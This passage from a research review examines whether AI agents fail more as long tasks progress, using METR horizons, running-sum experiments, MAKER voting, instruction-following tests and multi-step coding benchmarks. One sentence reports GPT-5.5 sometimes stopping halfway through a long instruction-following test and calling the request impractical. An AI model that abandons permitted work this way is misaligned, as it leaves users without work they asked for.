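Taken literally, this favors a rising hazard within tasks, but the evidence is weak. The method assumes that difficulty varies equally among short and long tasks, and long tasks are probably more likely to require something the agent can't do at all. Two runs of such a task will agree because both fail, regardless of how risk changes over time.

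The make-up of the suite also affects the shape of the curve. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates between the tasks of under a minute and the longer ones, exactly where the suite switches from single steps to HCAST. Nguyen and Fithian allowed difficulty to depend more flexibly on human time and found that it hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. This seems much more likely to be an accident of which tasks METR included than a 28-minute stretch of almost no risk, which is what a survival model would imply. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of human time. An agent that goes from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon has therefore improved a lot less than one that goes from 30 minutes to five hours.

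OpenAI's figures show the same pattern and have the same problem. Tasks in the longer band take about twice as long as those in the shorter one, so with a constant hazard, 46% success on the shorter tasks would imply 21% on the longer ones. The agents achieved 35%, which corresponds to a κ of about 0.4. In March the rates were 23% and 13%, which gives a κ of nearly 0.5. These values would make OpenAI's agents resemble METR's human contractors, but the mix of tasks may differ between the bands. The company reports 79% success at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models. If long tasks include more monitoring than short ones, success will fall slowly with length regardless of how the risk of failure changes during a task.

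METR's success rates drop more slowly with task length than they would under a constant hazard, so the poor results on long tasks that some people cite are not proof that agents deteriorate as they work. Researchers need evidence from within runs to show that the risk of failure either rises or falls during a run.

### Which people, and which attempts

The comparison between 0.37 and 0.6 depends on the human data, which are sparser than the data on agents. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its peers. Another problem is that the same people provide both the task lengths and the success rates that go into the human curve.

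METR computes a task's length from successful attempts only. If three people fail a task and a fourth, who happens to know the answer, finishes in 20 minutes, it counts as a 20-minute task with a 25% success rate. A few such tasks will lower the human success rate on short tasks and flatten the whole curve, which lowers κ. A task that nobody completes has no human completion time, and if an analyst leaves such tasks out of the human curve, people will look better at long tasks than they are.

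Failed attempts also provide information about how long a task takes, since someone who gives up after six hours would have needed longer than that to finish. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, agents' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's trend is much more robust than its estimate of any single horizon.

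ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are for both people and agents. It would also raise people's success rate on those tasks, but not agents'. This could explain part of the gap in κ between people and agents.

Ord's original worry, that the data pool people of different ability, could by itself explain much of the human curve. Suppose half the contractors had a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half a half-life of 10 hours, and both groups attempted tasks of every length. No one's failure rate would fall during a task, yet together they would succeed 51% of the time at an hour and a half and 22% of the time at 12 hours, almost exactly as in the human curve that Ord described. A twentyfold difference between contractors may be realistic, since contractors and maintainers differed in speed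 by up to 18 times, and a contractor who knows the right software library may have a similar advantage over one who doesn't.

People can also decide when to stop. A contractor who sees after ten minutes that a task is outside their field may well quit, so the long attempts are left to people who have some idea how to do the task. The low human κ would then partly reflect how well people judge their own chances. That skill is different from making fewer mistakes in the eighth hour than in the first, and o1's habit of giving up too soon suggests that o1 lacked it.

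### More time on the same task

A better test keeps the task fixed and varies the time. RE-Bench did this in 2024 with its seven research problems, giving people and agents graded scores that could keep improving. Agents led when time was short, and people gained more from extra time. At the time, this looked like good evidence that people keep making progress on long tasks where agents stall.

An agent types and reads much faster than a person, so it can try many more things in the same two hours, and some of its early lead may come from speed alone. METR later used the same tasks but scored each run only as a pass or a fail against an eight-hour human score. This hides the pattern, because an agent that led early and then stalled is scored the same as one that never made progress.

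METR has since compared people and agents by cost instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement, counting labor, the agent's running costs and the computing power for experiments. The agent is better value below that budget and the person above it.

METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods led to an estimate of about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas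 that didn't work.

Six models then started from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. At the human rate, $10,000 would buy an improvement of about 4%. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so even the best agent was worth using only for jobs that would cost a few days' pay if a person did them.

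This agrees with RE-Bench, and newer agents do not clearly depart from the pattern. But METR did not time anyone on the speedrun. It estimated the human time afterwards, and it stresses how uncertain the estimate is. The starting point may also have been unfair to the agents. By March 2026 the volunteers had already found the easy improvements, so if the 16 hours is an average that includes those, people starting from the same record would also have needed more than 16 hours.

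Both studies also measure whether an agent keeps improving its work, which is different from a rising risk of failure. An agent that improves a program by 1.5% and then runs out of useful ideas keeps that gain. On RE-Bench or the speedrun, it can always go back to its best version so far. The code-search agent was in a worse position because it had to get the fifth request right without losing the first four.

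## Controlled experiments with repeated steps and growing instructions

METR's long tasks differ from its short ones in more than length, so comparing them can't show whether agents get worse as they work. A cleaner test is to have a model repeat the same easy step. If the model makes more mistakes at step 100 than at step 1, the reason can't be that the steps got harder. Researchers have done this with sums and puzzles. They have also kept the work much the same while adding instructions or filling the history with other material.

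### The same sum, turn after turn

Sinha and colleagues used p^n to show how small gains in step accuracy lengthen the tasks a model can finish. They also tested whether step accuracy stays constant. They gave a model a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. If "drive" stands for 12 and "alone" for −40, the right answers are 12 and then −28. The dictionary contains all the knowledge the task requires and the sequence of words is the plan, so the model can only make mistakes in execution.

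The first tests used seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. A model with a steady accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to fail that often.

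The growing number of chances to make a mistake explains part of this, but accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model updates its previous total properly, even if that total was already wrong. A model that has 50 when it should have 40 still gets credit for adding 12 and reporting 62. An early mistake doesn't automatically lower later scores, so the decline means the models got worse at the same small task.

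Models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given each number and had to add it to a running total, and it fell faster when they also had to look up each number.

### Mistakes in the history

During such a run, the history gets longer and fills with the model's errors. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did. This tendency to make more errors after seeing one's own earlier errors is called *self-conditioning*. It possibly occurs because language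 models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and after many wrong totals, another wrong one is a likely continuation.

Larger models coped better with length but still self-conditioned. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, were the exception. The thinking versions of Qwen3 were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training with rewards for correct results may have weakened the models' tendency to continue the text. They also noticed that the models' reasoning never referred to their earlier answers.

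In the running-sum task, a model can easily ignore its earlier answers and add up the whole list again, because every word is still in the conversation. An agent that extends a program has to work on its own earlier output. The result for thinking models is encouraging, but it may not carry over to a growing codebase.

Self-conditioning only partly fits the definition of rising risk. If one mistake ruins the task, self-conditioning can't cause any more runs to fail, because the model has no errors to condition on until the run has already failed. It matters when a task tolerates some errors or allows repairs, because an agent that has made one mistake becomes more likely to make another. In the earlier model of clean and contaminated runs, it would lower the recovery rate. The decline under a correct history is better evidence for a rising hazard, but the largest models hardly showed it over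 100 turns.

One remedy is to hide a model's old errors by showing it only its most recent turns. Gemma3-12B lasted longer under this condition. This works because the next step requires only the latest total. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals helped less. Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step improved at first but used up their context sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made new arithmetic errors during the check.

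Thinking also lets a model do more steps in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave each model many words at once and found the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the error rate is constant, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

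These experiments differ from real work. An agent with a shell would write a short program and get every total right. On a software project, it chooses among many possible actions, more than one plan may be correct, and it can often go back and fix a mistake. Sinha and colleagues consider success on the running sum necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. They also read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, depending on the benchmark. But an agent may repeat a failed search simply because it has no better idea, and the record of the run can't show which explanation is right.

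### A million moves without a mistake

If a model's history causes errors, researchers can give each step to a model with almost no history. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. In earlier tests, a single model had to write out the whole solution, and its success rate collapsed beyond five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves.

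Their system, MAKER, makes a new call to a model for every move. The model receives the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns the next move along with the position that results. MAKER then repeats the question until one answer has k more votes than any other. Suppose a single answer is correct with probability p, which must be above one half, and make the pessimistic assumption that all wrong answers agree with one another. The vote then picks the correct answer with probability

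1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong, it has essentially no chance of finishing a million moves without voting. With a required lead of two votes, it finishes 35% of the time, and with a lead of three, 99.9% of the time. Raising the required lead by one more vote allows a task about a thousand times as long. A less accurate model needs a larger lead. If it gets one move in ten wrong, a lead of eight votes gives it a 98% chance of finishing.

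The formula assumes that the votes are independent. If something about a position causes the model to make the same mistake every time, more votes will confirm it. MAKER therefore discards any answer that is in the wrong format or exceeds 750 tokens, since both were signs that the model had gone wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. The first two votes had both been wrong on more moves than chance would predict, and discarding suspect answers reduced that number. One move still took 18 rounds of voting. The system completed the puzzle without an error using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, and a required lead of three votes.

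Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured how often models got single moves wrong in puzzles of different sizes. The error rate hardly changed as the number of disks grew. So when the history was short and correct, a move from a very long task was no riskier than a move from a short one. This fits the explanation that long tasks fail because each step adds another chance of error, with the chance per step staying level and voting making it extremely small.

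Sinha and colleagues had also tried voting on the running sum with Gemma3-12B, but it helped very little, probably because every vote was based on the same history, including the same errors, so the votes tended to be wrong together. Voting also can't correct a model that is usually wrong, and without reasoning their models failed as soon as a turn contained two words.

MAKER depends on steps that can be decided one at a time. Each move in the puzzle has a single right answer, so the system can count votes by checking whether answers match exactly. The position of the disks contains all the information needed for the next call. If one call had to produce many moves, two samples would rarely match in full, and the computation needed to choose an answer would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call. Exact matching would work even less well for programs, because two correct parsers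 will hardly ever match character for character, so someone would have to write a test for each piece instead.

Voting also exposes only the mistakes that most samples avoid. If most versions of the code-search program count columns in bytes, the vote will select a program with that hidden defect. On the first request, nearly every sample might have used the plain-text design, which would not have been wrong at that point. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy in advance and left open which important problems can be divided into steps this small.

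### Many instructions at once

As a project grows, the agent has more requirements to satisfy at each stage, even if each one is as easy as the first. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested this with nearly identical instructions in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* In their benchmark, IFScale, a model writes a business report that must include a list of 10 to 500 required words. With 500 required words, the best of 20 models included 68% of them.

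According to a review by Kutomanov (2026), the models in *Instruction Capacity* declined in different ways. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost flawless up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly, while GPT-4.1 lost accuracy at a steady rate. With lists of 150 to 200 words, models missed words near the end noticeably more often than words near the beginning. With longer lists, the misses were spread evenly.

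These limits have since risen sharply. In May 2026, Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* repeated the test on three of the original models and got similar curves. Newer models included all 500 words, so the company, which sells tools for monitoring agents, used a vocabulary of 10,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words when lists reached about 750, and it missed nearly half of them at 2,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. On the longest lists, Gemini 3.1 Pro used its whole output budget on reasoning and wrote little or no report, and GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped halfway and said the request was impractical. Arize ran few trials and calls for a more rigorous analysis, but the gain is too large to be noise.

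The same model, GPT-5.5, did much worse in a second test. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, asked 15 models to write a short text under one to 12 constraints, such as avoiding a certain letter, writing exactly three paragraphs or using no word longer than eight letters. GPT-5.5 did best, but it met all the constraints at once less than half the time when there were seven. Twelve of the models fell below half at three constraints or fewer.

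The difference comes partly from the type of instruction. A model has to include a required word only once, but avoiding a letter takes care in every word of the text. Vasileva found that as the number of constraints grew, compliance fell most for those a model has to track throughout. Scoring also contributes to the difference. Arize measures the share of instructions followed, so a report missing 50 of 5,000 required words scores 99%, while Vasileva's stricter score would count it as a failure. A client who asks for ten features wants all ten, so cumulative tests on a codebase are closer to the strict score.

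*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) gives success rates for single instructions, which can be multiplied to predict the strict score. Given one instruction at a time, GPT-4o followed it between 62% and 100% of the time, depending on which of 15 kinds it was. Even if instructions had no effect on each other, the model would follow all of ten typical ones about a third of the time.

But instructions do affect each other. In Vasileva's data, the average constraint held 72% of the time on its own and about 41% in a group of eight. The pooled figures don't fit the paper's description of the failures as nearly independent, which would make the chance of satisfying every constraint roughly the product of the separate chances. Eight independent chances of 41% multiply to less than 0.1%, but the models satisfied all eight constraints 5.7% of the time. This gap is largely due to the averaging problem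 described earlier, since a few strong models account for many of the complete successes. Some models' failures also seem to cluster in the same responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, satisfied 42% of individual constraints and 39% of complete prompts.

Outright conflict can't explain the drop from 72% to 41%, because Vasileva removed combinations of constraints that no text could satisfy. About 32% of random sets of four constraints were impossible, as were about 98% of sets of twelve. The pairwise-conflict model predicts nearly the same rise. If 6.2% of pairs conflict, 32% of sets of four and 98.5% of sets of twelve contain at least one conflict. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) left tension between instructions in their test and found that it was an important reason performance fell as they added more.

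Kutomanov did the most to keep the instructions equal. Each rule told the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so the rules were equally hard and none could interfere with the others. GPT-4o mini, an older and small model, made 95% of the replacements correctly with up to about 37 rules. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could handle only half as many rules. The number of rules therefore affects accuracy even when the rules don't conflict and the added ones are no harder.

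*AGENTIF* (2025) found a similar decline in real agent applications as instructions grew longer and had more constraints, though the longer instructions may also be harder in other ways.

These results support the idea that late failures come from accumulated chances to fail, but they also suggest that the end of a task can be harder in itself. If a model follows each instruction less reliably when there are more of them, the last stage of a growing project will be harder than the first, even for a fresh agent that starts from perfect code. None of the tests shows risk rising during a run, because the model received all its instructions at once.

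### Requirements that arrive one at a time

Adding requirements over a conversation is closer to what a client does. Kutomanov's review describes MMMT-IF, a benchmark in which a model answers questions about images over as many as 20 turns while up to six rules about the form of its answers build up. The share of rules the models followed fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised that share by 22 percentage points on average, so much of the trouble was in finding rules scattered through the conversation.

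The number of rules grew along with the length of that conversation, so the decline has two possible causes. SEQUOR, a benchmark from 2026, separates them by also testing a single constraint over 50 turns. Accuracy still fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last. Since the requirement stayed the same and only the conversation grew, this is fairly good evidence for rising risk. Replacing the constraint halfway through restored accuracy to its original level, but it then declined faster. The main weakness of this evidence is that a language model did the scoring. In another study in the same review, a model acting as judge passed 66% of answers to prompts with ten instructions, while a program passed 21%. A judge could produce a decline over time if its accuracy depended on the turn, though not if it were merely too lenient.

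Laban and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, kept the requirements fixed and varied only the point at which the model received them. They took complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into small pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. *Found in Conversation* (2026), which reuses the test, describes a control in which the model gets the same pieces in a single message. If the model does well with the single message and badly in the conversation, the wording of the pieces can't explain the difference.

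Models did much worse in the conversation. *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (2026) puts the average loss for leading models at 39%. Laban and colleagues divide the loss into lower aptitude, meaning that even a model's better attempts got worse, and lower reliability, meaning a wider gap between its better and worse attempts at the same task. All the models, including the most able, were very unreliable in conversation. Once a model took a wrong turn, it usually didn't recover.

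This supports delayed exposure more than rising risk. The model goes wrong partway through the conversation, perhaps by guessing a requirement the user hasn't mentioned yet, and the error shows up in the final answer. Similarly, the code-search agent chose a plain-text design before the client asked for structural search. But that agent had satisfied a complete request. A model in these conversations has only part of the problem and could wait or ask, so its guess is easier to call a mistake.

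*MAIGO* (2026) tries to remove the problem by training models with cleaned-up versions of the conversation history. The five models in *Found in Conversation* have 3 to 14 billion parameters and date from 2024, so tests on them can't show how large the gap is for the leading models of 2026.

### A long history of other work

An agent's history can also fill up with work unrelated to the current request. *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with agents that use live websites. The researchers split each task into two parts and inserted records of unrelated tasks between them, until the history reached 25,000 to 150,000 tokens. The second part omitted a detail that the agent had to recall from the first. For example, after looking for hotels near an airport, the agent might have to find restaurants near "that airport".

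The agents completed 40% to 50% of the tasks without the unrelated records, but less than 10% in the worst cases with them. At 150,000 tokens, GPT-4.1's success rate had dropped from 44% to 3%, and that of o4-mini, the only reasoning model in the test, from 46% to 21%. Most failed runs hit the step limit, often because the agent kept repeating an action that didn't work. Agents that never got back to the right website often carried on with the last unrelated task.

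The experiment changed more than the length of the context, so length alone may not explain the rising risk. When Chung and colleagues inserted the records of unrelated tasks, they also placed the agent on the website where the last of those tasks had ended. Without the records, the agent was still where the first part of its task had left it. The agent with the records therefore also had to work out where it should be and go there. Success fell sharply as soon as there was any unrelated history, and the mix of errors showed no clear trend as the history got longer.

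Across the different lengths, o4-mini completed 37% of the tasks in which it found its way back to the right site, compared with 46% when it had never left. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 25% and 44%. By this estimate, failing to get back accounts for more than half of the loss for o4-mini and a good part of it for GPT-4.1, although the tasks on which an agent found its way back may also have been easier. Having the agent summarize the relevant history before each action raised the success rates of three of the four models at 150,000 tokens. Starting the agent on the correct website in both conditions and stating the second request in full would isolate the effect of length.

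## Coding tests that replace the agent's earlier work with correct work

Researchers can copy a whole software project, so they can change the code an agent inherits and keep everything else the same. They give the same agent a late stage of a long task twice, once starting from the code it wrote in earlier stages and once from a reference state in which someone else has completed those stages correctly. The request and the tests are the same in both runs, so if the agent does worse on its own code, the difficulty of the stage can't be the reason.

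An agent may score lower on its own code because it failed an earlier stage and that failure still affects its results. It may also have passed every stage so far but left behind code that is harder to extend, which would be rising risk. SlopCodeBench can't separate these two explanations because it tests agents only on their own code. Three other benchmarks from 2026 compare agents' scores on their own code with their scores on correct code, and each reports a large gap.

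### The horizon residual

Peng and colleagues turn the comparison into a single number. They propose testing an agent on each stage from a reference state and multiplying the success rates to predict how often it should complete the whole task. The *horizon residual* is the natural logarithm of that prediction divided by the success rate of full runs:

Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed)

In the earlier example, the agent has an 80% chance of success on each of four repairs, so the predicted success rate for full runs is 41%. If the agent succeeds in only 10%, about a quarter of the predicted rate, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or 1.41. A residual of zero means that the combined chance of failure across the repairs explains the whole result. The residual can be negative, for instance if an agent becomes familiar with the code in the early stages and then works better in the later ones.

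The residual can be split by stage, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If q(i) is the success rate at stage i from the reference state, and r(i) is the success rate at that stage in full runs that passed every earlier stage, then stage i contributes ln(q(i)/r(i)). If the four repairs contribute 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the shortfall is largest at the third repair. The cause may be earlier, since a hidden defect from the first repair could surface there.

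Estimating the residual takes many runs, especially when full runs rarely succeed. With 50 tests of each repair and 100 full runs, the 95% interval around the estimate of 1.41 is about 0.8 to 2.1, and most of that uncertainty comes from the full runs.

The result also depends on what the separate tests give the agent. Besides correct code, starting fresh may give the agent a clean conversation, a new budget and a hint about how to divide the work. Peng and colleagues therefore treat the residual as a property of the test procedure and recommend repeating the calculation with other reasonable reference states.

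The residual is unaffected by anything that happens after a run's first failure, because the whole task has already failed by then. An average over individual stages counts later failures too, so the two measures can give very different impressions of the same runs.

### Three bugs in a row

In *CHAINSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) built 100 chains of real bugs from 54 Python projects. Each chain follows one project through successive bug reports whose fixes touch some of the same code. The chains contain 304 bugs in total, and 97 chains are three bugs long. Jin and colleagues create the reference state by applying the project developers' fixes for the earlier bugs. They kept only chains in which Qwen3.7-Max fixed more than half the bugs when starting from the reference state, because they wanted chains that agents could mostly solve one bug at a time.

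The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with three ways of managing context. On average, the agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when their earlier work was replaced with correct code, and 36.5% when they continued from their own code. The success rate was lower on their own code for all 21 combinations of model and context method. In that condition, an agent that failed to fix a bug went on to the next one with its faulty code still in place.

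Agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains when each bug started from the reference state, and in 17.0% when they worked on their own code. Taking 20.0% as the prediction for full runs gives a residual of ln(20.0/17.0), or about 0.16. The difference is small but probably real, since 17 of the 21 combinations did worse on their own code and only two did better. Spread over the second and third bugs, it means that an agent that had fixed every earlier bug was about 92% as likely to fix the next one as it would have been from the reference state.

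The results by position help explain why success per bug fell so much further. The table below shows the seven models' average results on the three-bug chains. The last column is calculated from the reference-state rates, assuming that a model that fails on one bug also fails on every later one.

| Bug | From the reference state | On the agent's own code | Predicted if one failure ruins the rest |
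|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55.4% | 55.8% | 55.4% |
| Second | 62.8% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Third | 64.9% | 21.9% | 22.5% |

The prediction multiplies the rates in the first column, so the figure for the second bug is 55.4% of 62.8%. It fits almost perfectly, though partly by luck, because at the third bug GPT-5.5 did somewhat worse than predicted (28% compared with 33%) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did somewhat better (15% compared with 12%).

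Most of the drop from 55.8% to 21.9% comes from runs that had already failed, so it doesn't show that agents that haven't yet failed become more likely to fail as they continue. Jin and colleagues interpret the drop as difficulty that compounds with depth. They are right that the later bugs are no harder in themselves, because success from the reference state rises along the chain.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much an earlier failure matters. About 22% of runs fixed the third bug and 17% fixed all three, so only about 5% fixed the third after failing an earlier one. At most 35% of runs can have fixed both of the first two bugs, so at least 65% failed one or both. Agents therefore fixed the third bug only about 6% to 8% of the time after an earlier failure, compared with at least 49% of the time after two successes.

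Part of this penalty may come from the scoring. To pass a later bug, the agent's code must still do everything that the developers' code did just before they fixed that bug, which can include their fix for an earlier one. In the dataclasses-jsonschema project, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a script that reproduced the second bug but never changed the program. At the third bug, several tests that were supposed to keep passing failed. Some of them may have been tests for the second bug that had never passed in the agent's copy. Jin and colleagues put 40% of the failures they analyzed in the category "broke working code", but this category can include code that only ever worked in the developers' version.

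They also tried to count the failures caused by an agent's earlier changes. In the setup that kept the full record of the work on each bug, they found 663 failures on second and third bugs. In 318 of them (48%), the same model had fixed the bug when it started from the reference state. Some of these differences must be due to chance. A model that fixes a bug 60% of the time, whatever state the code is in, will pass the reference test in 60% of the cases where it failed starting from its own earlier changes. Running the reference test twice would show how often the outcome changes by chance.

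The paper's figures are also not fully consistent. The success rates by position imply about 900 later failures in that setup, well above 663. An appendix groups the bugs by source and shows losses of only 2 to 11 percentage points in every group, which can't average out to the 22 points in the main results. Agents do worse on their own code in both sets of figures, but the size of the loss and the estimates above are uncertain.

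Keeping the conversation from one bug to the next made little difference on average. The success rate was 36.9%, compared with 36.5% when each bug began with a fresh conversation, although GPT-5.5 improved from 42.2% to 46.8%. The small average difference suggests that the damage was in the code. However, this was a mild test of long histories, because the longest context in a chain averaged 64,000 tokens with the conversation kept and 48,000 without it. Agents lost more in moving from the reference state to their own code when older history was summarized or a helper model made the edits. Their relative loss was 40% or 41%, compared with 33% when they kept their full record.

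### Fixes that do too little or too much

Jin and colleagues compare each agent's fix with the developers' own. An *undershoot* leaves out part of what the developers changed, while an *overshoot* changes something they left alone. Many agents had done both by the third bug. When Jin and colleagues could trace a later failure to a single shared file, the cause was an undershoot about nine times as often as an overshoot.

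In one overshoot, GPT-5.5 was fixing a bug in DSPy, a library for building programs on language models, and also edited a file that the developers' fix didn't touch. The next bug was in that file. GPT-5.5 could fix it from the reference state, but with its own extra edit in place, its attempt left four old tests failing. In an undershoot, GPT-5.5 changed only two of the seven files that the developers' fix changed in brutils-python, a package for Brazilian data formats. At the next bug, the test suite failed to load.

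However, an undershoot isn't always a mistake. In a chain from MONAI, a medical imaging library, the agent edited the two files that the bug report named. The developers had also reorganized three supporting files, and a later test relied on that work. The agent's change may still have done everything the report asked for.

The reference state can therefore contain preparation for requests that nobody has made yet, like the early parser in the code-search example. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a small portion of failures may come from requirements that nobody could have inferred from the earlier reports. A second reference state, in which an engineer fixes the earlier bugs without having seen the later ones, could measure this. If agents did no better from that state than on their own code, much of the apparent damage would be due to a lack of foresight.

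### Runs that stop at the first failure

ChainSWE mixes clean runs with runs that have already failed. *EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with fail-stop scoring, which ends a run at its first failed stage and gives no credit for later ones. The benchmark has 26 tasks and 227 rounds, with 5 to 15 rounds per task. The agent keeps its code and conversation throughout, and the tests are cumulative.

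In the longest example described, the agent builds a command-line tool in Go that processes data files and must give identical output every time. Later rounds add commands and reverse earlier decisions. Round 5 changes how the tool computes checksums, the short codes that reveal whether a file has changed. Round 10 renames the field that stores them, and round 15 changes the checksums for individual rows. The final tests cover the whole tool, even though the last request looks minor. In the first three rounds across all tasks, agents passed 43% of rounds that only extended the program, 32% of those that corrected earlier behavior and 25% of those that overturned an assumption. These differences mostly disappeared after round 3.

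Under the main score, MT@4, an agent gets four attempts at each task, and a round counts as passed if at least one attempt passes it. Averaged over 13 agents, the pass rate falls from 46.7% in round 1 to 26.9% in round 3, 21.3% in round 5 and 7.7% in round 10. These are survival rates, so an agent that fails round 1 in all four attempts also counts as failing rounds 2 to 10, which it never reaches.

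Dividing one survival rate by another gives a better idea of the risk at each round. An agent's risk of losing its last remaining attempt was 53% at round 1, about 24% at each of rounds 2 and 3, about 11% at each of rounds 4 and 5, and about 18% at each of rounds 6 to 10. The later rise is doubtful because the set of tasks changes. Every task has at least five rounds, but only 12 have a ninth and only five have a tenth. Over rounds 6 and 7, where all but one of the tasks remain, the risk stays at about 10% a round.

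The pooled hazard falls here over the first five rounds, as it did in Gus Hamilton's fits to METR's tasks. People cite the declining pass rates in the same data as evidence that agents get worse, but the survival rate on a fixed set of tasks can only go down, even when the hazard falls. The falling hazard doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work, either, because runs by weak agents and runs on hard tasks end early.

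The benchmark also has a single-round score, for which an agent attempts each round once from a reference state. This score stays between 52% and 57% in rounds 3 to 8. The gap between it and MT@4 reaches 33 points by round 5 and 41 by round 8, which Shen and colleagues take as evidence that accumulated code causes much of the decline. But MT@4 depends on passing every round so far, while the single-round score is the chance of passing just one, so the gap would widen even if an agent's own code were as good as the reference.

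Claude Opus 4.7 passes 76.7% of single rounds. If it kept that rate in a nine-round task, which is about the average length, one attempt would earn 33% of the credit on average, and the best of four independent attempts would earn 69%. Its actual MT@4 was 54.0%, which is between the two, as expected when attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. It also completed 42.3% of tasks in at least one of its four attempts, compared with the 32% predicted for independent attempts. Compounding alone could explain this agent's totals.

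Some weaker agents score below even the single-attempt prediction. Qwen3.5-397B passed 44.1% of single rounds, which predicts 9% of the credit from one attempt, but it earned 4.6% from the best of four. The cause may be damage from its own earlier code, or the difficulty of round 1, in which the agent has to build a substantial program. Agents passed round 1 less often with four attempts than they passed later rounds with one attempt from the reference state. Fail-stop scoring makes credit for all later rounds depend on passing round 1, while the single-round average gives round 1 no special weight.

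Claude Opus 4.6's scores are some evidence against a pure compounding explanation. It had the best single-round score, 78.9%, but its MT@4 was 44.0%, ten points below Opus 4.7's. Compounding alone would have put it slightly ahead of Opus 4.7. With 26 tasks, though, a ten-point difference may be noise.

Calculating a proper residual would require multiplying each agent's single-round success rates within each task and comparing the result with how often single attempts complete that task. The paper doesn't report this, but it does give the share of cases in which all four attempts passed, which was 31.4% at round 1 and 7.7% at round 3. Together with MT@4, these figures imply that a single attempt succeeded 35% to 43% of the time at round 1 and 12% to 22% at round 3. Surviving attempts must then have passed between 54% and 79% of rounds 2 and 3. That is about the same as or better than agents'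 success rate in later rounds when they started from the reference state, but the survivors were also stronger than the average agent.

Shen and colleagues report a more direct comparison, in which agents could pass 57.0% of their failed rounds when they started from a reference state. The share rises from 15.0% at round 1 to 59.0% at round 7. The number of failed rounds also rises, from 886 to 2,931. Fewer runs reach round 7 than round 1 under fail-stop scoring, so the count must include rounds that the agent never attempted. The analysis therefore shows that an agent stopped early could often have handled later requests from correct code, but it doesn't show that the agent's own code made those requests harder. At round 1 there is no earlier work to replace, so both tests begin from the same state, and the 15.0% gives a rough idea of how often a second try succeeds by chance.

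Weaker agents tend to have their first failure earlier in a task, as expected if they are more likely to fail in any given round. Shen and colleagues divide each task's rounds into fifths. For the weakest agents, 57.4% of first failures came in the first fifth, compared with 29.4% for the middle group and 14.4% for the three strongest agents.

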